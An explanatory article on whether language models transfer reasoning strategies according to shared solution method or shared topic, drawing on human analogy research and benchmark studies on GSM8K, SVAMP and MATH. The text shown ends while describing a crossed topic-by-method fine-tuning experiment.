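# Does the transfer of reasoning strategies in language models follow structural similarity between tasks?

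## Reasoning strategies, demonstrations and two kinds of similarity

In research on language models, transfer is a change in a model's performance on one task after it has learned from examples of another. A language model is a program that predicts text from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining, after which it can learn a way of solving problems from relatively few worked examples. Researchers disagree about when such learning carries over, for instance from combinatorics to geometry or from mathematics to programming, and about what the two tasks must have in common. The answer matters to anyone choosing training data. A team that wants a model to improve at probability could collect more probability problems, or problems on any subject that can be solved in a similar way. Most of the controlled experiments use open models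 with roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which are far smaller than the strongest commercial systems.

A reasoning strategy, or solution method, is a reusable way of solving a class of problems. Double counting and invariant reasoning are two examples from the experiments in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026). In double counting, the solver counts one collection in two ways and sets the two totals equal. In invariant reasoning, the solver finds a quantity that stays fixed through every permitted change and uses it to work out which outcomes are possible.

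### How a model learns from examples

A demonstration is a worked example that includes its solution steps and appears in the prompt or the training data. The source is the task that the demonstrations come from, and the target is the task on which researchers test for transfer.

A model can acquire a strategy from examples in three ways. In prompting, the user puts demonstrations in front of a new question, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to reproduce the given solutions word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at each problem, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Here, an attempt earns a reward if its final answer is correct.

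Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, compared three kinds of SFT with one kind of RL. The simplest SFT used questions and final answers without reasoning. For distillation, they had a stronger model write out its reasoning and kept only the responses that reached the right answer. In the third kind, called Self-Taught Reasoner, the model trained on its own correct solutions. Their RL method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampled 16 attempts at each problem and gave a reward of 1 to each attempt that was correct and in the required format, and 0 to the rest.

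Strictly speaking, the last two procedures use no outside demonstrations. The training set supplies only problems and answers, so the solution method must come from what the model already tends to try. For example, RL cannot reward double counting if the model never attempts it.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Test problems are in-distribution when they come from the same pool as the demonstrations, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. For a model trained on part of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the remaining GSM8K problems are in-distribution, while problems from SVAMP or MATH, two other mathematics benchmarks, are out-of-distribution.

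Experimenters partly decide where one pool ends and the next begins. Lin and colleagues wrote the same planning problems as ordinary prose, as graphs and as Python code. The task in each problem is to find the shortest time needed to complete a set of steps, some of which can run in parallel. One algorithm solves all three versions, but Lin and colleagues still treat prose as a new distribution for a model trained on graphs, because the form has changed.

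The label is relative only to the demonstrations, so a benchmark that is new compared with a few hundred demonstrations may still resemble much of the pretraining data. A low starting score does not rule this out. DeepSeek-Math-7B, an open model whose pretraining focused on mathematics, scored 0.0 percent on both sets of combinatorics problems that Goudarzi and colleagues gave it before any further training. They warn against reading such scores as an absence of mathematical knowledge, since the score also depends on the prompt format, how the model generates text and how the software extracts the final answer. A later gain could therefore come from a new method or from better use of one already present in the pretraining data.

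### Three problems, two likenesses

The difference between topic and method is easiest to see in a small example.

- **The committees.** A club has 12 members. Each member sits on 3 committees, and each committee has 4 members. How many committees are there?
- **The quarrels.** A club's 12 members sit on three separate committees, of 3, 4 and 5 people. Whenever two members of different committees quarrel, both move to the third committee. Can all 12 end up on one committee?
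- **The solid.** A solid has 20 corners. Three faces meet at every corner, and every face is a pentagon. How many faces does it have?

Double counting solves the committees problem by counting the committee seats in two ways. Counting by member gives 12 × 3 = 36 seats. Counting by committee gives 4 times the number of committees, so there are 9 committees.

The quarrels problem involves nearly the same people and committees, but counting seats twice doesn't solve it. It needs an invariant, which is that the three committee sizes always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 0, 1 and 2. Each quarrel moves one person from each of two committees to the third. Losing one person and gaining two change a remainder in the same way, so all three remainders shift together and stay different. If everyone sat on one committee, the sizes would be 12, 0 and 0 and the remainders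 would all be 0, so this can never happen.

The problem about the solid is set in geometry instead of clubs, but the committees solution works again almost line for line. It counts the pairs made up of a corner and a face it belongs to. Each of the 20 corners belongs to 3 faces, so there are 20 × 3 = 60 pairs. Each face has 5 corners, so 60 is also 5 times the number of faces, and the solid has 12 faces.

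Two problems have surface similarity when they are alike in wording, topic or format, as the committee and quarrel problems are. Goudarzi and colleagues measure this with text embeddings, which turn each problem statement into a list of numbers so that statements with related content lie close together, and with TF–IDF, which scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Two problems have structural similarity when similar steps or methods solve both, as with the committee and solid problems.

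Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, distinguish surface features from structural ones by asking whether a feature affects reaching the goal. The solution still works if the committees become choirs, so "committee" is a surface feature. If the committees have different, unknown sizes, the second count no longer yields an answer, so equal size is a structural feature.

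However, a problem's structure depends on how it is solved. Someone who recognizes the solid as a dodecahedron can give the answer from memory without counting. Goudarzi and colleagues allow for this in their labels, which describe the reference solution to each problem and do not rule out other valid methods. Any claim that two tasks "share a structure" therefore rests on a judgment about how solvers will approach them.

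### What the human studies found

Psychologists drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 on average for the doctoral students, 8.6 for the undergraduates), but they sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates sorted by objects and layout, giving reasons such as "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students sorted by the physical law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy, even when neither the diagrams nor the equations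 looked alike. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates, which fits the idea that they had to work out something the wording did not supply.

To check this reading, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that crossed objects with physical laws, including a pair that differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the set entirely by surface features. He put two momentum problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 problems by the intended laws. Each of these results comes from one person, though, and later studies found a less clear contrast. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface likeness impaired experts'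 judgments too, and that novices could use principles. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the task in three introductory classes, and their findings contrast with those of 1981. Sorting also doesn't directly test transfer, since the participants never had to solve the problems they sorted.

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed a theory of what carries over from one domain to another in an analogy. Gentner separates the attributes of an object, such as being yellow, from relations between objects, such as one revolving around another. In making an analogy, people pair up the objects of two domains, discard their attributes and try to keep their relations. When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is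 yellow. They also discard some relations. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because it belongs to a connected system of relations that includes attraction, distance and orbit. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

The three problems fit the theory. Members correspond to corners, committees to faces, and "sits on" to "is a corner of", and the equality of the two counts connects those relations in one system. The committee and quarrel problems share objects but not that system, so they are close to what Gentner calls a mere appearance match.

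*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) is the usual reference for evidence that people can carry a method from one subject to another. It used the psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. About 10 percent of people find it unaided. According to Holyoak and Koh's summary of the earlier experiments, about 30 percent found it after reading a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small units along several roads, and about 75 percent found it once the experimenters told them to use the story.

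Gick and Holyoak compared people who read one such story with people who read two. The second story might be about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. Participants summarized the stories, wrote down how they were alike, and then tried the radiation problem, first without a hint and then with one. Readers of two stories found the solution more often at both stages. Those whose written comparison captured the common idea, which Gick and Holyoak call a schema, did best. A summary, a statement of the principle or a diagram helped little when participants had only one story, but the same statements and diagrams helped a lot when they had two. A student replication that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023 reproduced the result for verbal statements.

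Comparing the stories seems to account for much of the transfer. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) gave two stories to each person in two groups of 19 and asked only one group to compare them. Without a hint, 47 percent of the group that compared the stories found the solution, against 16 percent of the other group. After a hint, the rates were similar (68 and 74 percent). In a second experiment, participants spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, and the rates without a hint fell to 11 and 10 percent, about the same as for people given no story.

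The evidence is less clear on whether the two stories have to differ in subject. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning Depends on One's Learning Strategy*, a later article, reports that Gick and Holyoak found two unlike stories helped more than two similar ones. Catrambone and Holyoak compared two military stories, two fire stories and one of each, and found no difference. However, so few people in that experiment succeeded without a hint that an effect would have been hard to detect.

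Holyoak and Koh varied the two kinds of similarity separately. Their participants read about repairing a light bulb with converging beams before they tried the radiation problem. The beams were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound. Several beams were needed either because one strong beam would shatter the glass, which matches the danger to healthy tissue, or because no single machine was strong enough. When both similarities were present, 69 percent of participants found the solution unprompted, compared with 13 percent when neither was. Each similarity contributed about equally. Once participants had a hint, the type of beam no longer mattered (68 percent for lasers, 64 for ultrasound), but the reason for using several still did (78 percent for the fragile glass, 54 for the weak machines). So surface similarity helped people think of the earlier case, and structural similarity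 helped them both think of it and use it. Gentner (2025) notes in *Analogy* that the wider claim that people retrieve past cases mainly by surface features has since met objections.

### From people to language models

These experiments suggest, but do not establish, the hypothesis that demonstrations sharing a method with the target should help a model more than demonstrations sharing only its topic. Goudarzi and colleagues, who take their own hypothesis from this literature, point out that human categorization is a different process from learning through parameter updates on worked solutions. Gick and Holyoak's participants also read only one or two stories, whereas a fine-tuned model may go through several hundred solutions several times. Holyoak and Koh could ask their participants whether they already knew the radiation problem, and they excluded the one who did, but experimenters have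 no equally simple way to check what a model met in pretraining. Lin and colleagues add that people can carry a procedure into a new form with minimal exposure, while the models in their experiments needed extended training in that form.

The effect of a shared method is also hard to isolate. The committees problem and the solid problem both take one multiplication and one division, and the quarrels problem is harder than either. If practice on the committees problem raised a model's score on the solid problem but not on the quarrels problem, the cause could be the shared method or the similar difficulty. The gain might also come from a training procedure that brings out an ability the model already partly had.

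There are three views of what determines transfer. The first, the shared-method view, is that demonstrations help when their solutions use the method that the target problem requires, whatever the subject. The second is that demonstrations help most when the source problems are about as hard as the target problems. The third is that transfer depends mainly on the training method and on what the base model could already do, and much less on similarity between the tasks.

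## What gains on GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH can show

A simple way to look for transfer is to train a model on one public benchmark and test it on another. In mathematics, researchers often do this with GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH, three collections of problems released in 2021. GSM8K seems to have more in common with SVAMP than with MATH, but comparing the gains on SVAMP and MATH after training on GSM8K is a weak test of the shared-method view. A reported gain depends on several choices that have little to do with transfer, and SVAMP differs from MATH in difficulty as well as in method.

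### Three collections of problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that human workers wrote for OpenAI. About 7,500 of them are for training and the rest are for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps, most of them a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A problem in the same style would be:

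> A baker makes 45 rolls on Friday and twice as many on Saturday. She packs Saturday's rolls in boxes of 6 and sells each box for 4 dollars. How much does she earn from Saturday's rolls?

The solution takes three steps: 45 × 2 = 90 rolls, 90 ÷ 6 = 15 boxes, and 15 × 4 = 60 dollars.

SVAMP contains 1,000 simpler problems, at the level of grade four or below, and it began as a response to a flaw in older collections. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story. The best model of the time still gave the expected answer to 64 percent of the problems in one collection and 78 percent in another, so it must have relied on patterns in the stories. To make such shortcuts less useful, Patel and colleagues took 100 seed problems from ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of a collection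 of elementary problems called ASDiv. Each seed needed only one operation. They then varied the seeds by hand, as in this example:

> A bus carries 15 people and a tram carries 9. Four people move from the bus to the tram. How many people are on the bus now?

Suppose a bus carries 15 people and a tram carries 9, and four people move from the bus to the tram. The bus then has 15 − 4 = 11 people. If the question asks about the tram instead, the answer is 9 + 4 = 13. If the four people move from the tram to the bus, the bus ends up with 15 + 4 = 19. Mentioning the tram before the bus, or adding a taxi with 2 passengers, leaves the answer at 11. Changing the question or the facts alters the calculation but keeps most of the wording, while reordering the text or adding an irrelevant fact changes the wording but not the calculation. Patel and colleagues wrote 1,098 variations for SVAMP and dropped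 the 98 that needed more than two operations. The remaining 1,000 problems need 1.24 operations on average. The best model scored 82.2 percent on ASDiv-A and 43.8 percent on SVAMP.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, including Prealgebra, Geometry, and Counting and Probability. Hendrycks and colleagues label each one with a difficulty level from 1 to 5 instead of a number of steps, and the solutions range from a couple of lines to a long chain of algebra. A problem in the style of the Number Theory section would be:

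> How many two-digit numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7?

The smallest such number is 17. The pattern repeats every 35, the smallest number divisible by both 5 and 7. The others are therefore 52 and 87, and the answer is 3. The arithmetic is no harder than in the baker problem, but the solver has to notice the repetition. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 MATH problems to university students, one who disliked mathematics solved 8 and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent on MATH.

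### How close models are to the ceiling

The strongest models now solve almost every problem in GSM8K and MATH. In April 2026 CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 99.7 percent on GSM8K and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.2 percent. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a little under 2 percent of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, so differences between scores this high mean very little.

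Recent MATH scores usually come from MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. Vals AI's *MATH 500* page lists 96.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 96.0 percent for GPT-5 as of January 2026, though the company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists 99.4 percent for GPT-5 at its high setting. The two GPT-5 scores differ by 3.4 points, or 17 problems, on nominally the same model and test, a larger gap than several of the transfer gains below.

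Even small models get close to the maximum score on SVAMP. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports best results of about 93 percent, from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the spread of scores among models of the same period shrinks to zero. No choice of training examples could produce a visible gain on a saturated test, so experiments with these benchmarks need smaller or older models that still get many problems wrong. Saturation also doesn't prove that a model is reliable. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues removed mislabeled and ambiguous problems from fifteen popular benchmarks. They found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems, and that errors in the answer keys had hidden these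 failures.

### From a score to a gain

Software scores a model on the target benchmark by extracting each final answer and comparing it with the answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Researchers subtract a baseline accuracy and report the difference in percentage points, so a rise from 40 to 55 percent is a gain of 15 points. Some also compare the gain on other tasks with the gain on the training subject, as in the Transferability Index, which belongs with the third view.

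This procedure records only whether the answer is right, not how the model reached it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. A gain on the target could therefore come from a transferred method, better arithmetic or a lucky shortcut. Scores also vary by chance. A model that can solve 70 percent of all problems of a certain kind will usually score between 67 and 73 percent on a sample of 1,000.

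The choice of baseline can matter more than either of these. Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on five sets of word problems before training it themselves. It averaged 57.3 percent when they only asked it to think step by step and 84.5 percent when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. A trained model that scored 80 percent would show a gain of 22.7 points over the first baseline but a loss of 4.5 points from the second.

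Part of that 27-point difference may come from the form of the answers. In MATH, the software looks for the final answer inside a special box command, so a model that solves the problem but writes the answer elsewhere can get no credit. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false theorems by finding counterexamples, with no GSM8K or MATH problems in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, its score on MATH-500 rose from 13 to 55 percent, while its score on GSM8K went from 83 to 82. They attribute much of the low starting score on MATH-500 to answers that did not follow the template, a problem the base model did not have on GSM8K. After the same fine-tuning, the model also recognized none of 347 true theorems as true when the prompt resembled those used in training. The GSM8K score rose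 only after reinforcement learning, to 88 percent, and this smaller gain is better evidence of improved reasoning than the 42-point gain on MATH-500.

Test problems that appeared in the pretraining data distort the result in a different way. MATH is especially exposed because many of its problems come from competitions whose questions are freely available on the web. In *SMART*, Liu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) assume that their models had already been trained on GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv, and give this as their reason for adjusting only a small part of each model. If a model has memorized the target problems before fine-tuning, the baseline is too high and real transfer may go unnoticed. Fine-tuning on similar problems could also help the model recall answers it had not been producing, and the resulting gain would be mistaken for transfer.

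Changing the names and numbers in known problems, as the benchmark GSM-Symbolic does with GSM8K, is a partial check for memorization. Wang and Zhang's version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.3 percent on GSM8K and 80.6 percent on GSM-Symbolic after ordinary solution training and reinforcement learning. The drop could come from memorized problems, though new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

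Finally, gains in points are hard to compare across different starting scores. A model that rises from 50 to 75 percent gains 25 points, and one that rises from 90 to 95 percent gains 5, but both halve their errors. It helps to also report the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the difference between the baseline and 100 percent. This measure is imperfect too, because the last few errors may be the hardest to remove, and training can't fix mistakes in the answer key.

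### What the experiments found

*MuggleMath* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) was among the earliest careful tests of transfer from GSM8K to MATH. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite every GSM8K training problem in five ways, such as changing the numbers, adding a percentage or combining several ideas, and then write the solutions. They fine-tuned several versions of Meta's LLaMA on the enlarged set, AugGSM8K. The in-distribution effect was large. LLaMA-2-13B scored 50.0 percent on GSM8K after training on the original problems and 74.0 percent after training on most of the enlarged set.

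Adding tens of thousands of similar problems to GSM8K had almost no effect on MATH scores. LLaMA-2-13B scored 6.0 percent on a sample of 500 MATH problems after training on MATH alone, 9.4 percent after training first on the original GSM8K problems, and between 7.8 and 9.4 percent after training first on various parts of AugGSM8K. The extra problems added nothing to whatever help the original ones gave, even in Prealgebra, the MATH subject most similar to GSM8K. The original problems gave the 13-billion-parameter model some benefit there, but with the enlarged set the benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss.

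Every model in this comparison also trained on MATH, so the experiment measured what GSM8K data adds to MATH training, not what it achieves alone. Scores below 10 percent also create a floor effect, since a model might learn something useful from GSM8K yet still fail to finish a competition problem. Each percentage point is just five problems. The models did have room to improve, though. When Li and colleagues enlarged the MATH training set in a similar way, LLaMA-2-7B went from 6.5 to 23.1 percent on the MATH test. That set of 300,000 examples helped little on GSM8K, where it raised the model's fine-tuned score from 40.3 to 45.4 percent, whereas 30,000 examples derived from GSM8K itself were enough to reach about 58.

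The same kind of training appeared to help much more on simpler word problems. After training on AugGSM8K, LLaMA-2-7B's score rose from 38.0 to 70.9 percent on SVAMP and from 60.9 to 89.8 percent on MAWPS, an older collection of elementary problems. Li and colleagues suspect that these sets resemble GSM8K so closely that they are hardly out-of-distribution.

SMART produced a less encouraging result on the same target. Liu and colleagues wanted a model to choose a good strategy at the first attempt from three options: reason step by step, split the problem into smaller questions, or write a short program. These are much broader than strategies such as double counting, since each can express almost any method. The model tried a strategy on each training problem and switched to another if its answer was wrong. It then trained on the strategies that had worked, as if it had chosen them first.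 The training problems were variants of GSM8K. The table compares each trained model with the best of three baselines. Each baseline tested the untrained model on one strategy, with eight worked examples.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 40.4 → 55.6 (+15.2) | 65.6 → 68.2 (+2.6) | 68.0 → 70.9 (+2.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 → 67.9 (+11.0) | 71.7 → 70.9 (−0.8) | 71.3 → 72.3 (+1.0) |
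| Qwen2 7B | 81.9 → 85.4 (+3.5) | 89.3 → 90.3 (+1.0) | 89.5 → 90.5 (+1.0) |

A ceiling effect can't explain the small gains on SVAMP and ASDiv, because training removed at most 10 percent of the errors on those benchmarks, compared with between 19 and 26 percent on GSM8K. Most of the changes on SVAMP are also small enough to be due to chance.

On GSM8K, the untrained Gemma did best when it wrote programs (40.4 percent), just ahead of step-by-step reasoning (40.0). On SVAMP, programs were its worst option, at 51.6 percent against 65.6 for step-by-step reasoning. If Liu and colleagues had picked the best strategy on GSM8K and kept it as the baseline for SVAMP, they would have reported a gain of 16.6 points instead of 2.6. Comparing with the best baseline on each benchmark is the stricter test. Gemma increasingly favored programs during training, which suited GSM8K better than SVAMP. This may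 be one reason the learned choices transferred poorly.

The models also learned more than how to choose a strategy. When Liu and colleagues made the trained Gemma reason step by step on every GSM8K problem, it still scored 49.7 percent, almost 10 points above the untrained model using the same strategy. Letting it choose added another 6 points. The difference between MuggleMath's 33-point gain on SVAMP and SMART's 2.6-point gain may also be partly due to the starting models and the source of the solutions. MuggleMath's LLaMA-2-7B started much lower and learned from GPT-written solutions, while SMART's models learned from their own successful attempts.

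Wang and Zhang tested an idea closer to the shared-method view. Ordinary solution training shows the model complete solutions, which mix the method with the numbers of one problem. They instead had a larger model describe the steps with variable names, without calculating anything, and trained the smaller model on these descriptions, which they call meta-thoughts. For the baker's problem, the meta-thought would be to double Friday's rolls, divide by the number of rolls in a box and multiply by the price of a box.

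Wang and Zhang trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, both with meta-thoughts and with ordinary solutions. On GSM8K and SVAMP, which they count as in-distribution, the models averaged 87.41 percent with meta-thoughts and 83.50 with ordinary solutions, a difference of 3.91 points. Out of distribution, the averages were 79.22 and 71.87, a difference of 7.35 points. The out-of-distribution averages cover ASDiv, MAWPS, questions about tables (TabMWP), GSM8K problems with much larger numbers (GSM-Hard) and SVAMP again, which they classify differently in different comparisons. Leaving SVAMP out would widen the out-of-distribution difference to 8.0 points. Wang and Zhang then added reinforcement learning to both approaches, using a reward for well-placed confidence when training with meta-thoughts. The differences shrank to 2.10 points in distribution and 3.86 out of distribution.

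They conclude that abstract steps help most when the problems change. But the models trained on ordinary solutions made more mistakes out of distribution, which left more room for improvement. Meta-thoughts removed nearly the same share of errors in both settings, about 24 percent in distribution and 26 percent out of distribution. A fairer conclusion is that the advantage of meta-thoughts carried over to the other benchmarks roughly intact. That is still notable, given how little of SMART's gain carried over.

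The size and even the direction of the gain again depend on the baseline. Out of distribution, meta-thought training scores 13.5 points higher than the untrained models without examples and 7.35 points higher than ordinary solution training, but 0.75 points lower than the untrained models given a few worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary solution training scored about 8 points lower than the models given examples, so much of the 7.35-point gain reflects the harm that training on full solutions can do to capable models.

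Wang and Zhang also checked whether meta-thoughts helped merely because they were shorter than full solutions. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the training texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.0 percent on GSM8K after training on meta-thoughts and 81.4 percent after training on full solutions. It scored only 78.5 percent after training on solutions that were about as long as the meta-thoughts but kept the numbers. This is good evidence that removing the numbers matters, but it comes from GSM8K alone and doesn't show that the models transferred particular methods to new kinds of problems.

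### Structure and difficulty change together

Li and colleagues attribute the weak link between GSM8K and MATH to differences in difficulty, solution style and the mathematics required. Any of these differences could explain the result. The table below sorts the targets by structure and difficulty, with GSM8K as the source.

| | Target easier than GSM8K | Target harder than GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearer in structure** | SVAMP | *empty* |
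| **Farther in structure** | *empty* | MATH |

SVAMP is closer to GSM8K than MATH is because it uses the same four operations in the same sort of stories. It is also easier than GSM8K, and all three untrained models in SMART scored higher on it. MATH often requires methods that GSM8K never does, such as finding when a pattern of remainders repeats, and it is much harder for both people and models.

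With only two cells filled, no amount of data can separate the effects of structure and difficulty. Suppose that training on GSM8K produces a gain of *g* on a target that is easier and far in structure. Let *s* be the extra gain when the target is near in structure, and *d* the change when the target is harder. The gain on SVAMP is then *g* + *s*, and the gain on MATH is *g* + *d*. If an experiment found a gain of 30 points on SVAMP and none on MATH, then *s* − *d* would be 30. Structure could account for the whole difference (*s* = 30, *d* = 0), as could difficulty (*s* = 0, *d* = −30) or any mixture of the two. Repeating the experiment with more models or more test problems would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is due to each.

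A target that is near in structure but harder would separate *s* from *d*. Its gain would be *g* + *s* + *d*, so subtracting the gain on MATH would leave *s*, and subtracting the gain on SVAMP would leave *d*. This assumes that a shared method adds the same number of points on easy and hard problems. Testing that assumption also requires a target that is easy but far in structure.

GSM-Hard could fill the near but harder cell, since its problems are GSM8K problems with bigger numbers. After meta-thought training, Wang and Zhang's models scored between 42 and 67 percent on it, compared with 83 to 89 percent on GSM8K. But almost all of the added difficulty is in the arithmetic, and a model can know exactly what to do and still multiply two large numbers incorrectly. A better target would use the same method in a problem where the method is harder to find or carry out.

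The far but easier cell needs problems that are simple but call for a different kind of reasoning. For example, how many socks must someone take in the dark from a drawer of red, blue and green socks to guarantee a matching pair? The answer is 4, because the first three could all be different colors. A child can solve this, but it has little to do with chains of arithmetic. The level 1 problems in MATH may not all be easy enough, because Hendrycks and colleagues assign level 1 to the easiest problems within each subject. A level 1 problem in Precalculus may therefore be harder than one in Prealgebra. An experimenter would need to rate all the problems on one difficulty scale, based on people's judgments or the failure rates of many models.

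Reversing the direction doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the source along with the target, and MATH covers a much wider range of subjects and methods than GSM8K does. This makes it harder to interpret the 5-point gain that Li and colleagues found on GSM8K after training on MATH, which seems to belong in one of the empty cells because GSM8K is an easier target and far from MATH in structure. Wang and Zhang used harder tests. They trained models on GSM8K and tested them on competition problems, including the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Their full method beat standard training by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average, depending on the model. The comparison includes no untrained model, so we can't tell from it whether training on GSM8K helped with competition problems at all.

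A more promising design keeps the target fixed and changes the source. Every model is then tested on the same problems, with the same answer format, ceiling and risk of earlier exposure, so those distortions largely cancel out. MuggleMath includes a rough version of this comparison. LLaMA-2-7B reached 70.9 percent on SVAMP after training on AugGSM8K and 53.0 percent after training on the enlarged MATH set. On TabMWP, which asks questions about tables, training on AugGSM8K gave 35.6 percent and training on the enlarged MATH set gave 41.9. The better source evidently depends on the target. But AugGSM8K is closer to SVAMP than the enlarged MATH set is in both method and difficulty, so we can't tell which similarity accounts for the higher SVAMP score.

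To remove it, experimenters would have to build some training sets that share a method with the target but differ from it in difficulty, and others that match its difficulty but use a different method. The sets would need the same number of examples, with solutions written in a similar style. Someone would also have to label the method behind each problem, because benchmark names and subject headings don't identify it.

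## The view that transfer follows the shared solution method

On this view, a model learns a sequence of steps from a worked example, and those steps help on any problem that requires them. Fine-tuning could plausibly produce this kind of transfer, since a model trained on hundreds of solutions that begin by looking for an unchanging quantity should be more likely to begin that way on a new problem, whatever its subject.

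Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found signs of something similar in pretraining. They estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced one calculation, such as finding the slope of a line, tended to influence other calculations of the same type in a similar way. Factual questions showed no such pattern. The answer to a factual question appeared in its 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one, while the answers to calculations almost never did. The models therefore seem to draw on documents that demonstrate a procedure. But questions about slopes share a topic as well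 as a procedure, so either could explain the similar influence.

The experiment by Goudarzi and colleagues, from October 2026, pulls the two apart, and it is the best evidence for the shared-method view.

### Crossing topic with method

Goudarzi and colleagues combined two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting. This gives four sets of problems, or cells. The committees and quarrels problems from the first section would fall into the two combinatorics cells. Two more examples fill the probability cells:

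- **The gamblers.** Two players have 3 and 5 coins. They bet one coin at a time on a fair toss until one of them has all 8. What is the chance that the player with 3 coins wins?
- **The hats.** Ten people leave their hats in a pile, and each takes one at random. On average, how many people get their own hat back?

The invariant in the gamblers problem is the first player's expected number of coins, which stays at 3 because each toss is fair. That player ends with 8 coins with probability *p* and otherwise with none, so 8*p* = 3 and *p* is 3/8. For the hats, a solver can count the matches between people and hats across all possible arrangements. Each of the ten people gets the right hat in a tenth of the arrangements, so there are as many matches as arrangements. Counting the same matches by arrangement then gives an average of 1 match per arrangement.

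| | Probability | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| **Invariant reasoning** | The gamblers | The quarrels |
| **Double counting** | The hats | The committees |

Goudarzi and colleagues used each of the four cells in turn as the target. For each target, they trained one copy of a model on the same-approach source and another on the same-topic source, then tested both copies on the target, which neither had trained on. For example, when the target is the cell with the gamblers, the same-approach source is the cell with the quarrels, which has the same method and a different topic, and the same-topic source is the cell with the hats.

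Each cell has 500 problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the problems and solutions for a given topic and method, then solved each problem eight more times with no instruction about the method. Three other large models labeled the method in the new solutions. A problem stayed in the set only if all three agreed on its label and it met a criterion for similarity in wording. To check the answers, two of these models solved every problem twice without seeing the reference solution. Goudarzi and colleagues replaced 83 problems with inconsistent answers, then read 50 of the remaining problems themselves and found no errors.

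They trained five base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Each training run used 450 worked solutions from one cell and kept the other 50 for monitoring. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small number of added ones. With four cells, five models and three random seeds, there were 60 runs.

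### Why the target rotates

For a target *τ*, the result of interest is the contrast

*δ*(*τ*) = *A*(same-approach source → *τ*) − *A*(same-topic source → *τ*),

where *A*(*σ* → *τ*) is the percentage of problems in *τ* that the model answers correctly after training on the source *σ*. A positive contrast means that same-approach training worked better. The headline figure for each model is the average over the four targets and three seeds.

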